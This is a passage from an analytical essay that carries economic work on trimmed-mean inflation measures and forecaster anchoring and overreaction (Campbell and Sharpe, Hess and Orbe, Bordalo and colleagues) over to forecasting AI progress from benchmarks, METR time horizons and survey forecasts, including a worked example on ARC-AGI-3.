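Rupert reaches a more negative conclusion. He used 172 months of CPI data to test whether the gap between headline and trimmed inflation predicts where the trend will go next, and found no effect (t ≈ 0.6).

Both results can be right because they concern different questions. When headline inflation is above the median, the model used by Verbrugge and Zaman can predict that the headline will fall as the temporary part disappears. Rupert asked whether extreme price changes are an early sign that other prices will follow, and in his data they aren't. It is therefore safe to ignore the extremes when estimating the trend, but doing so when forecasting the headline over the next year or two loses useful information.

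### Weights chosen for predictive power

Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Forward-Looking Core Inflation*, let the data decide how much each component should count. In simplified form, their method chooses weights w that minimise

Σ (future headline inflation − Σ wᵢ · current change in component i)² + penalty,

where no weight can be negative. The penalty discourages extreme weights, which would otherwise fit accidents in the past data. This kind of method is "supervised" because the known outcomes guide the choice of weights. A volatile component can get a large weight if its movements have been a good guide to later inflation, and a steady one can get almost none.

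A second version sorts the components by the size of their price changes each month, then gives weights to positions in the ranking instead of to particular goods. For example, it might give more weight to the component at the 70th percentile than to the one in the middle if the former better predicts future inflation. The result is a trimmed mean in which past forecasting performance determines what is trimmed.

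In tests on US and euro-area data, both versions improved forecasts of medium-term inflation before and after the pandemic. The ranked version did especially well, mainly because it trimmed very asymmetrically. It showed the first upward pressure in mid-2020, when the ordinary median was falling, and it quickly picked up the turning point in 2022.

In each test, the researchers set the weights using only data from before the forecast, so the test of the weights is fair. But they designed the method after the surge, knowing which episode existing measures had missed, so the tests are a less fair check of the method itself. The next large change in inflation will be a better test.

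Decades of monthly data make this approach possible. The ECI has 59 benchmarks and only a few dozen record-setting models, so a supervised method would have more weights to estimate than outcomes to learn from. The penalty would determine the weights almost entirely, keeping them close to whatever defaults the forecaster began with.

### When a filter helps

A filter improves a forecast if the movement it removes later reverses and the removed items don't lead the rest. A short calculation shows how the two conditions interact. Suppose that a component with weight w in an index jumps by x more than the other components. A share r of the jump later reverses. The jump is also an early sign of wider change, so each of the other components later gains an extra λx. A forecaster who ignores the jump will underestimate the index's eventual level by

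x · (w(1 − r) + (1 − w)λ),

and one who counts it in full will be wrong by

x · |wr − (1 − w)λ|.

Ignoring the jump gives the smaller error only if

r > 1/2 + λ(1 − w)/w.

If the other components don't follow at all, λ is 0 and the filter helps whenever more than half of the jump reverses. But if the component that jumped has a weight of 10% and the others eventually gain 5% as much as it did, the filter helps only if more than 95% of the jump reverses. If the others gain 6% as much, the filter does harm even when the jump reverses completely, because they make up 90% of the index.

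A forecaster can ignore a jump in a volatile component if its effect on the quantity being forecast will reverse. Suppose gasoline jumps by 20% and stays at the new price. The price level is permanently higher, but inflation over the following year returns to normal because gasoline has stopped rising. Ignoring the jump was therefore right for forecasting inflation but wrong for forecasting the price level.

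Inflation studies test forecasts of a growth rate, whereas AI forecasts usually concern a level, such as the date when capability will reach some threshold. A permanent jump in capability brings that date closer. The success of trimmed means in economics therefore supports leaving a jump out of the estimated pace of AI progress, but not out of the estimate of current capability.

### Benchmarks that take turns

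No published study appears to have tested a core measure, a trimmed mean or supervised weights on AI indicators, so the case for or against using them has to rest on whether AI data meet the same conditions.

Benchmark gains seldom reverse, because the record score on a fixed test falls only if someone corrects an error. So r is close to 0 in the formula, and a forecast of the level should nearly always include the gain.

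Because benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve, the fastest-rising benchmark at any time is likely to be the one whose difficulty best matches the current models, and so the most informative. Filters that remove or down-weight whatever moves most would remove that benchmark first, a problem that price indexes mostly don't have.

Rupert discusses a similar danger in measuring inflation, using an example from Waller in which sharp price rises rotate among three goods. If two of the goods rise by 2% in each period and the third by 5%, true inflation is 3%. A filter that drops the extremes gives 2% in every period, because it removes the 5% rise each time as if it were an exception, even though one of the goods always has such a rise.

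Rupert grants that the example is valid but finds little sign of it in the CPI, where headline and trimmed inflation averaged 3.02% and 3.01% over the last three years. Benchmarks resemble Waller's three goods much more than the CPI does. Suppose ten benchmarks have difficulties 10 ECI points apart and slopes of 0.2, and the best model's capability rises 10 points from the middle of that range. On the ECI's curve, one benchmark gains 46 percentage points, two gain 22, two gain 4 and the other five gain less than 1. The mean gain is 10 percentage points, but it falls to 6.7 without the highest and lowest gains, and the median is only 2.3.

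When capability rises by another 10 points, a different benchmark gains 46 points and the filters are again wrong by about the same amount. If harder benchmarks keep replacing saturated ones, the underestimate grows each period, even though these scores contain no noise.

Rupert recommends trimming more from one end than the other when prices are persistently skewed. That would be hard to do for benchmarks because the right trim depends on how many are saturated and how many are still too hard, and those numbers change whenever someone adds a new test. The Dallas Fed has decades of data, but its trims still failed when the skew reversed.

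A better solution is to convert scores to a capability scale before looking for outliers. In the example, every benchmark then shows the same gain of 10 ECI points, so there is nothing to trim. A result stands out on that scale when it doesn't fit the model's other scores, which is a much better reason for suspicion than a large rise. The forecaster still has to trust the curve used to convert the scores.

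Some movements in AI data reverse, and filters suit these better than lasting ones. A promotion can temporarily raise revenue, and leaked questions can inflate a test score until the next version replaces them. If the cause is known, correcting the figure is better than trimming it, because a correction removes only the false part.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test case

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much these choices matter. The foundation reports that people can solve all of the puzzles. When it released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and its earlier results.

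The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test, and is the figure to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Putting 99.9% into the series would add 37 points that come from the change of harness, and much of that gain would vanish when the next model took the test on the standard harness, so this jump is a good example of one to exclude.

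ARC-AGI-3's rise to 62.7% is different. If an index averaging ARC-AGI-3 with nine other benchmarks stood at 40 in March, and the other nine each gained 5 points over the next six months, the index would rise by 10.7 points, but the median gain across the ten benchmarks would be 5. The table shows when the index would reach 70 under three treatments of ARC-AGI-3's rise.

| Treatment of the ARC-AGI-3 jump | Index now | Assumed gain per half-year | Months until the index reaches 70 |
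|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 45.0 | 5.0 | 30 |
| Count it in the level only | 50.7 | 5.0 | 23 |
| Count it in the level and the pace | 50.7 | 10.7 | 11 |

Ignoring the jump is hard to defend, because the gain is unlikely to reverse. A different developer's model more than doubled the July score within two months, so that score wasn't a fluke. Projecting the same pace forward is also hard to defend, because ARC-AGI-3 added 6.2 points to this index in half a year but has only 37 points left to gain, which would add at most 3.7 to the index. Unless scores on other benchmarks start rising faster, the middle row is the best of the three.

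They might speed up if the jump was the first sign of a general advance. The puzzles require a model to work out unfamiliar rules by experiment, and a model that has become much better at this could soon improve at many other tasks. In the formula, λ would then be above 0, and even the middle row would give too late a date. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast as before fits this interpretation, but it doesn't show that the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came first.

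Developers may also have worked specifically on this prominent new benchmark, in which case the jump is narrower than it looks and other scores won't rise similarly. Part of the jump could also be a late sign of earlier progress. If ARC-AGI-3 has the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, 0.21, a gain of 10 ECI points could have raised the score from 0.06% to 0.5% without anyone noticing. Rising from 0.5% to 62.7% would take another 28 points, or about two years at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The models did it in less than six months, so either this ability improved far faster than the general trend or the benchmark has a much steeper slope than its predecessor.

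Later models' scores on other benchmarks will help to separate these explanations. If the developers whose models did unusually well on ARC-AGI-3 go on to release models that improve faster on other benchmarks, the jump was an early sign of faster progress, and the forecaster should raise the estimated pace. Until then, a forecaster can publish the index with and without ARC-AGI-3. If the gap between the two versions closes because the other benchmarks catch up, leaving ARC-AGI-3 out would have been a mistake.

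## What studies of professional forecasters show about recent readings

After a jump like the one on ARC-AGI-3, a forecaster has to judge how far to revise the estimated pace of progress. In principle, the gain of a Kalman filter gives the right revision, but someone has to choose the filter's inputs, and people may consistently overreact or underreact to new readings. The evidence on whether they do comes from surveys of professional economic forecasters and from laboratory experiments, not from AI forecasting.

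### Anchoring and overreaction

Anchoring means keeping a forecast too close to a reference value. Overreaction means revising a forecast by more than the news warrants. A forecaster can make both errors at once, even though they sound like opposites.

Suppose that the highest ECI score usually rises by 3.5 points a quarter, and that last quarter it rose by 8. If a fifth of such a departure typically carries over to the next quarter, the best forecast is 3.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 4.4 points. A forecaster who puts 75% weight on that forecast and 25% on the last reading will predict 0.75 × 4.4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.3 points. This forecaster has anchored on the last reading and also overreacted to it, because the prediction is 1.8 points above the usual 3.5 when only 0.9 was justified.

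Someone who anchors on their own earlier forecast of 3.5 makes the opposite mistake and moves too little, perhaps to 3.7. Saying that forecasters "anchor", without saying on what, is therefore not very informative.

### Campbell and Sharpe's test

Campbell and Sharpe (2007), in *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices*, tested whether professional forecasters stay too close to the latest published figures. They used surveys by the firm Money Market Services, in which economists predicted upcoming US data releases, and tested the consensus forecast, defined as the mean of the economists' answers. They give the period as 1990 to 2006, though the individual series start between 1992 and 1996.

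Their model of an anchored forecast is

F = k · E + (1 − k) · P,

where F is the forecast, E is the best estimate and P is the recent past, either last month's value or the average of the last three months. Nobody can observe E directly. But the actual figure equals E on average, so the average surprise (the actual figure minus the forecast) is E − F. Solving the equation for E then gives

average surprise = ((1 − k)/k) · (F − P).

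With k = 0.75, the coefficient is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Suppose retail sales didn't grow last month and the best estimate for this month is growth of 1.2%. The anchored forecast is 0.9%, which is 0.9 points above last month's value, so the formula predicts a surprise of 0.3 points, the amount by which the forecast falls below the best estimate. Anyone who knew the forecast and last month's figure could have improved on the forecast. If k is 1, the coefficient is zero, and the gap between the forecast and last month's value doesn't help predict the surprise.

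Campbell and Sharpe tested ten series. The table shows the eight with a significant coefficient, using whichever version of P fitted better.

| Series | Anchor | Coefficient | Implied weight on the anchor | Share of surprises' variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer confidence | Last month | 0.71 | 42% | 12% |
| New home sales | Last month | 0.53 | 35% | 5% |
| Durable goods orders | Last 3 months | 0.49 | 33% | 13% |
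| Retail sales without cars | Last month | 0.29 | 22% | 15% |
| Consumer prices | Last 3 months | 0.26 | 21% | 15% |
| Retail sales | Last month | 0.25 | 20% | 25% |
| Non-farm payrolls | Last 3 months | 0.25 | 20% | 3% |
| Industrial production | Last month | 0.14 | 12% | 7% |

The two exceptions were core consumer prices and a survey of manufacturers. Core prices were a poor test because economists predicted the same monthly rise of 0.2% about two-thirds of the time.

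Correcting for anchoring may help only slightly, even when forecasters put a large weight on the anchor. Even a perfect correction would have lowered the root-mean-square error by only about 2.5% for new home sales, where the gap between the forecast and the anchor explains 5% of the variance in forecast errors, and by 13% for retail sales, where it explains 25%.

Forecasters who keep every forecast near the long-run average would also make predictable errors. To rule this out, Campbell and Sharpe gave the forecast and the past value separate coefficients. If forecasters anchor on the past value, the coefficients should be equal in size and opposite in sign. For consumer confidence they were 0.76 and −0.74, and only core prices clearly failed the test. The results also changed little when they excluded months that followed an unusually large move, so extreme readings don't explain the pattern.

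Campbell and Sharpe then tested whether investors had noticed. They split each surprise into the part that the gap predicts and the rest, and measured how US government bond yields changed from five minutes before each release to ten minutes after. An unpredictable surprise of typical size in payrolls moved the two-year yield by 6.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), while a predictable surprise of the same size moved it by 1.1 basis points. The predictable part had no statistically significant effect for any release, so bond traders apparently corrected the forecasts themselves. But the estimates are imprecise, and in three of eight tests Campbell and Sharpe could not rule out that yields responded equally to both parts.

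### The reply from Cologne

In *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, a University of Cologne working paper, Hess and Orbe (2011) call the bias "a statistical artifact". They ran the same regression on 23 US series over a longer period and at first found similar results, with a coefficient that was significant for 18 series and positive for 16 of those.

They then tested whether a forecaster could have used the result at the time. For each month, they estimated the coefficient from only the previous ten years, corrected the next forecast, and compared its error with that of the uncorrected forecast. The correction significantly improved forecasts of two series, lowering the error by nearly 8% for consumer confidence and by less than 6% for durable goods orders, but it made forecasts of two others significantly worse. For retail sales, the most predictable series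 in Campbell and Sharpe's study, the error rose by about 15%, though not significantly.

The correction failed partly because the coefficients were unstable. For consumer confidence, the estimate ranged from −0.31 to 1.43 depending on the ten-year window. The possible gains were also small. In Campbell and Sharpe's data, the gap explained about 11% of the variance on average, so a perfect correction would have cut errors by about 6%. An improvement that small is hard to detect, so its absence is only weak evidence that the bias doesn't exist, though it is much stronger evidence that correcting for the bias isn't worthwhile.

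Hess and Orbe attribute the positive coefficients to the breadth of analysts' information. Analysts certainly know more than the past values of a series, since their forecasts beat a carefully chosen statistical model of those values for all 23 series, usually by more than 20%. On average, other economic releases explained 36% of the part of the forecasts that past values couldn't account for. Hess and Orbe split each coefficient into a part due to inefficiency and a part due to this extra information. The extra information accounted for more than half of the coefficient in 11 of the 16 series with positive coefficients.

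Extra information can't produce a positive coefficient if analysts use it fully. If other releases justify raising a forecast by 1 point, an analyst who raises it by 1 point will be right on average. The gap between the forecast and last month's value then won't predict the surprise, however much better the forecast is than a statistical model. The coefficient becomes positive only if the analyst raises the forecast by less, say by 0.75 points, which leaves a predictable surprise of 0.25. In Hess and Orbe's formula, too, the extra-information part is zero when analysts give that information its best weight, and positive only when they give it too little.

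Campbell and Sharpe were therefore right that past consensus forecasts of these releases were too close to recent values. Hess and Orbe were also right that a forecaster at the time could rarely have gained by correcting for this bias. Neither study establishes why the forecasts were too close. Campbell and Sharpe (2009) acknowledge in the published version of their paper that forecasters' strategic incentives could produce the same pattern as a psychological habit.

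### Regressing errors on revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a test that looks at how forecasters revise. It requires two successive forecasts of the same outcome and fits the line

outcome − new forecast = a + b · (new forecast − old forecast).

Forecasters underreacted if b is positive, because outcomes then tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, and overreacted if b is negative, because outcomes then tend to fall short of the revised forecast. Suppose forecasters raise their inflation forecast from 2.0% to 2.5%. If inflation after such a revision averages 2.8%, then b = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If it averages 2.4%, then b = −0.1/0.5 = −0.2.

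The algebra is the same as in the anchoring test, except that the old forecast is now the anchor. If forecasters move only a share k of the way from the old forecast to the outcome, b is (1 − k)/k. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) estimated b at 1.2 for consensus forecasts of US inflation. That gives k = 1/2.2 ≈ 0.45, so the consensus moved less than half as far as it would have with full information.

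Information takes effort to collect, and each forecaster may see only a noisy part of it, so a cautious revision may be the best that person can make. These studies therefore didn't conclude that forecasters are irrational. The consensus forecast alone can't show whether individual forecasters make good use of what they know.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, therefore also ran the regression on individual forecasters. Their data come from two long-running US surveys, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, each with around 40 forecasters at a time. They studied 22 series of forecasts made about a year ahead, some starting in 1968 and all ending in 2016. The table shows the slope b for some of these series.

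| Series | Consensus | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| State and local government spending | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Ten-year government bond rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month government bill rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The consensus slope was positive for 17 of the 22 series, 9 of them significantly at the 5% level, so the consensus mostly underreacted. The individual slope was negative for 14 series, 8 of them significantly, so individuals mostly overreacted. For unemployment and short-term interest rates, however, even individuals underreacted.

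Individuals overreact on average, but most forecasters' records are too short to confirm that they do so individually. For most variables, only 20% to 30% of forecasters had a significantly negative slope, though even fewer, about 5%, had a significantly positive one.

### How individuals can overreact while the consensus underreacts

A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a large group of forecasters shares the same old forecast, and the outcome will be 4 points above or below it with equal probability. Each forecaster sees a private signal equal to the true change plus an error of +4 or −4, also with equal probability. If the true change is +4, half of the forecasters see +8 and half see 0. If it is −4, half see 0 and half see −8.

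A forecaster who sees +8 can be sure that the true change is +4. One who sees 0 learns nothing, because that signal is equally likely whether the true change is +4 or −4. The best revision is therefore always half the signal. If everyone revises by 50% too much, a signal of +8 leads to a revision of +6.

| When the true change is +4 | Best revisions | Revisions 50% too large |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters who see +8 revise by | 4 | 6 |
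| Forecasters who see 0 revise by | 0 | 0 |
| The consensus moves by | 2 | 3 |
| The consensus is too low by | 2 | 1 |
| Slope for individuals | 0 | −1/3 |
| Slope for the consensus | 1 | 1/3 |

In the last column, the forecasters who revised by 6 went 2 points too far, so the slope for individuals is −2/6 = −1/3. But the consensus moved by only 3 when it should have moved by 4, so its slope is 1/3. The consensus moved too little because half of the group saw nothing worth reacting to and left their forecasts unchanged, and the other half's overreaction wasn't large enough to make up for this.

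In the middle column, every forecaster revises perfectly, yet the consensus underreacts even more strongly. Each forecaster rightly discounts a noisy signal, but averaging cancels most of the noise, so the group should discount the average signal much less.

This could explain Campbell and Sharpe's result, because they too studied a consensus. If economists start from last month's level of consumer confidence and each adds a little private information, their average will stay too close to last month's level even if none of them is biased. The explanation also fits the behaviour of bond yields, since a market price combines what many traders know. It is weaker for series such as retail sales, where a good forecaster wouldn't start from last month's growth because high months tend to precede low ones.

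Bordalo and colleagues explain the individuals' overreaction with a model called diagnostic expectations, in which people exaggerate the probability of whatever the latest news has made more likely. After good news, they overestimate the chance of very good outcomes. The model multiplies the correct response to news by 1 + θ, where θ measures the exaggeration. Three ways of estimating θ gave averages of 0.59, 0.42 and 0.5, so forecasters reacted to news about 50% more than they should have. The numerical example uses θ = 0.5.

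### When overreaction is strongest

In the survey data, individual forecasters overreacted more when a series was less persistent, with departures from normal that faded faster. The correlation between persistence and the individual slope was 0.49, but this estimate is rough because there were only 22 series and several of them overlap.

Surveys can't settle how forecasters respond to recent readings, because nobody knows exactly what the forecasters knew or how the economy generates the data. An experimenter can control both. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) reports a large randomised experiment in which participants forecast series that a computer generated from a fixed rule. Participants overreacted to the most recent observation, and did so more strongly when the series was less persistent and when they forecast further ahead.

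People who overestimate persistence would show both effects. Suppose a reading is 10 points above normal and someone believes that 90% of any departure from normal lasts from one period to the next. They will forecast 9 points above normal for the next period, which is right if the true figure is 90% but 7 points too high if it is 20%. The error also grows with the forecast horizon. If the true figure is 80%, the forecast is 9 points instead of 8 for the next period, which is 12.5% too high, and 5.9 instead of 3.3 five periods ahead, which is 80% too high.

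The cause is probably more complicated, because standard models of expectations did not easily explain the differences between the experiment's conditions. In an earlier version of the paper, *Overreaction and Working Memory*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020) propose that people use past information imperfectly and give too much weight to the latest observation because it is fresh in their minds.

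An earlier experiment suggests that the two errors coexist. Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, found that participants projected recent changes too far forward and also held on to their old forecasts, though the first tendency was considerably stronger. Participants showed little sign of learning from experience.

Economists are still testing the rival models of overreaction. *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025; revised July 2026) uses an experiment to compare diagnostic expectations with two alternatives, overconfidence in private signals and mistaken beliefs about persistence.

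These results matter for AI because a burst of fast growth is much more likely to fade than a genuine jump in the level of capability. Forecasts of the automated coder also project growth years ahead, and participants in the experiment overreacted most at long horizons. If people who forecast AI behave like these participants, their worst mistakes will come from treating a jump in the level as a lasting change in the growth rate.

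Suppose an index normally rises 14 points a year, has risen at a rate of 20 points a year for the past six months, and is now 30 points below a target. It would reach the target in about 26 months at the old pace and 18 months at the new one. If only a fifth of the increase in pace lasts, the index will rise 15.2 points a year and reach the target in about 24 months. Using the latest pace would therefore make the forecast date about eight months earlier, when the evidence supports a change of about two months.

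### Other explanations for the survey results

Forecasters may not report what they believe. Someone who fears being wrong alone will stay close to the consensus, which looks like underreaction, while a forecaster who wants to be the only one to predict a surprise will exaggerate private information, which looks like overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues could test this because one of their surveys is anonymous and the other publishes names. If a wish to stand out caused the overreaction, it should be stronger in the survey with names. However, the slopes for the ten-year bond rate were nearly equal (−0.19 in the anonymous survey against −0.18), and for the rate on top-rated corporate bonds, overreaction was stronger in the anonymous survey (−0.22 against −0.14). Strategic reporting therefore can't fully explain the economists' overreaction. It could matter more in AI, where many forecasters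 publish under their own names and some work for organisations with a stake in the result.

Revising also takes effort and can look indecisive. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, found that professionals change their inflation forecasts rarely but by large amounts. Their model explains this with a fixed penalty for each revision and a concern for what other forecasters say. Such a forecaster underreacts to a run of small news items, then revises all at once. In Bordalo and colleagues' quarterly data, by contrast, only about 7% of consumer-price forecasts stayed the same from one survey to the next, so penalties of this kind can't explain much there.

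Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, finds instead that individual forecasters stay too close to their own past forecasts and smooth their response to new information, in every survey he examined and for a wide range of variables. According to Bordalo and colleagues, part of his evidence is that forecasters who were far from the consensus later move back towards it. When Bordalo's team adjusted for this movement, they found that individuals still overreacted to their own news, often more strongly than without the adjustment. A forecaster can drift back towards the consensus between surveys and still react too strongly to new information.

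Sung (2021), in *Modeling Over-Reaction in Survey Forecasts*, shows that imperfect memory of past observations could explain both underreaction and overreaction. In her model, forecasters reason correctly but underreact when they forecast the near future and overreact when they forecast the distant future. If she is right, better records would reduce both errors more than better reasoning would.

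Noise in the forecasts can also look like overreaction. If someone mistakenly enters a forecast that is 1 point too high, the revision is 1 point too high and the outcome falls 1 point short, which pushes the slope down. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors at one horizon with revisions at another, and the slopes were still negative. This check rules out mistakes in single numbers as the explanation, but not a mistake that affects all of a person's forecasts at once.

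The most serious doubt concerns changes in the economy. Half of the forecasters took part for 16 quarters or fewer, while the surveys cover decades in which the behavior of inflation and interest rates changed greatly. Frydman, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable*, disputes the common view that the error-on-revision regression is evidence of predictable errors. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* concludes that they do not, because the economy's structure changes in ways that nobody can foresee.

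Suppose the slope was −0.6 for twenty years and then 0.2 for the next twenty. A regression on all forty years would show a slope of about −0.2 and suggest a steady tendency to overreact. But a forecaster who had learned from the first twenty years to shrink every revision would have made their forecasts worse in the next twenty. Bordalo and colleagues' main slopes come from whole samples, so they don't show that forecasters could have used them at the time. Hess and Orbe tested whether forecasters could have used corrections for anchoring at the time, and most of the corrections failed.

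Unstable slopes are a weaker objection to the experiments, because participants overreact even though the rule that generates the data never changes. Together, the surveys and experiments are fairly good evidence that individuals tend to overreact to recent readings, especially when changes don't last. They don't provide a correction factor precise enough to apply to someone's forecasts.

### Revising alone and averaging a group

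Individual forecasters can't learn much from their own track record. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, errors in the consensus forecast of nominal GDP are about 2.4 times as large as the revisions. Even at a ratio of 2, the slope from regressing errors on revisions has a standard error of about 2/√n for n independent revisions. Someone forecasting AI progress would therefore need 400 revisions, or 100 years of revising every quarter, to distinguish a slope of −0.2 from zero.

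Forecasters have to rely on the published evidence instead. In Bordalo and colleagues' data, the median forecaster's slope is typically around −0.2, which would mean cutting each revision by about a fifth. That is reasonable for an intuitive revision of the pace of AI progress. There is much less reason to shrink a revision of the current level of capability when there is good evidence of a jump. A revision calculated with a gain needs no further shrinking, because the gain already allows for noise.

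Until forecasts of the automated coder resolve, their revisions provide a rough check, since good forecasts shouldn't move in a predictable direction. Campbell and Sharpe cite a 1987 study by William Nordhaus, who found that GDP forecasts tended to be revised repeatedly in the same direction, a sign that forecasters had held on to their old views for too long. Revisions that keep reversing suggest overreaction. A few revisions prove little, however, because four in a row will all go the same way by chance one time in eight.

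The right way to adjust an average of forecasts depends on whether the forecasters have different information. If they do, shrinking each forecaster's revision before averaging makes the consensus worse. In the numerical example, it raises the consensus error from 1 point to 2. It is better to move the consensus further in the direction it has already moved. With a slope of 1/3, the example's revision of 3 points becomes 3 × (1 + 1/3) = 4, which eliminates the error.

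If the members all have the same information, averaging doesn't reduce their overreaction. If everyone in the example had seen the same signal of +8, they would all have revised by 6, and the consensus would have been 2 points too high. Bordalo and colleagues' model predicts that the consensus underreacts less as more of the information becomes public. They suggest this is why it hardly underreacts for long-term interest rates, where everyone can see market prices.

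Most AI forecasters watch the same few public charts, so their consensus probably resembles the one for long-term interest rates more than the one for GDP. If so, moving it further after a striking METR result or ECI score would add to a shared mistake. Such an adjustment makes more sense when forecasters have separate evidence, for example if one has tested unreleased models and another has seen a company's task records. Hess and Orbe's corrections rarely helped, so leaving the consensus unadjusted is safer unless the person averaging the forecasters' estimates knows their evidence is separate.

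## How AI forecasts have fared, and how to test a set of indicators

AI forecasters have a short track record compared with economists. Nearly all of it concerns benchmark scores and revenue about a year ahead, because nobody can score a forecast of the automated coder yet.

### Forecasts that outcomes have tested

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the best 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the general public, from a stated baseline of 1.5 hours, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median can therefore be right only if no later model that year beats this one by more than about 10%. (Naam's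 figure for the same model, 4 hours, is already above all three medians.)

Forecasts in an earlier survey, from November and December 2025, missed by more. The median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Later models may score lower because the benchmark's problems change over time, but the experts were forecasting the best score, which can't fall below 33%.

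That 33% is noisy. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If ten such models each tried independently, the chance that at least one would do so is almost 40%. A forecast of the record score on a small benchmark should therefore be well above the typical score, and overlooking this may explain part of the experts' miss.

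Bad luck is a less plausible explanation when forecasts keep missing in the same direction. In a September 2025 paper, the Forecasting Research Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY).

Not every group of forecasters is too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than the institute's panel did.

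| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

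These forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, and they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. These ranges contained the outcome 81% of the time on average for the five benchmarks, close to the intended 80%, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Six outcomes are a small sample, even though many people forecast them.

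Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is also weak evidence of who is right over the longer term. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

### Whether the stated baselines acted as anchors

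The institute's panel forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at year-end, only 2.3 times the stated baseline of 1.5 hours. That may reflect anchoring, but a panelist could have reached nearly the same number by extrapolating from a long trend window. The survey opened on 20 April, 255 days before the end of the year. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, it would reach 3.7 hours by year-end at METR's doubling time since 2019, 5.8 hours at the doubling time since 2023, and 11 hours at the one since 2024.

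In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes a similar problem with their own forecast and explains the reasoning behind it. In January 2026 the researcher forecast a year-end 50% horizon of 24 hours. The long trend gave somewhat under 20 hours, and the researcher raised that figure in case progress had sped up. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours at the doubling time since 2023 gives about 45 hours. The forecast was only a little above the long trend, although the researcher knew that the recent trend might be much faster.

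The panel's forecasts of when a model would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours are harder to explain by the choice of window. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. Even the slowest of METR's three trends rises from 1.5 hours to 8 hours by August 2027. The experts forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. Reaching 8 hours from there takes 1.2 doublings, so a date in 2030 implies that each doubling takes about two and a half to three years. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have thought of 8 hours as far from 1.5 and picked a distant year without working out the growth rate.

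A baseline can also mislead if it is out of date. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, so panelists could have known that the 1.5-hour baseline left out a stronger model. In the 2025 survey, the stated revenue baseline of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated baseline. Applying the same multiple to the correct baseline would have given $21.8 billion, closing 40% of the gap between the median forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold. A forecaster who multiplies a wrong starting value will go wrong even without any pull towards the baseline, so this error is different from anchoring.

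The SWE-bench Verified forecasts are evidence against a strong anchoring effect. Some respondents reasoned from an outdated score of 55%, because the organisers updated the figure several weeks after the survey launched, but the median forecast was still 7 points too high.

The best test would be an experiment in which the institute randomly showed half of a panel the latest reading and the other half the full history without singling out any value. If the first half's forecasts were closer to the latest reading, the stated baseline would be acting as an anchor. An easier check is to compare answers from before and after 8 May, although people who answer late may differ from those who answer early. Campbell and Sharpe's regression would also work, but it needs dozens of questions with known outcomes. A single question with an outcome above the median isn't enough to distinguish anchoring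 from a slow trend.

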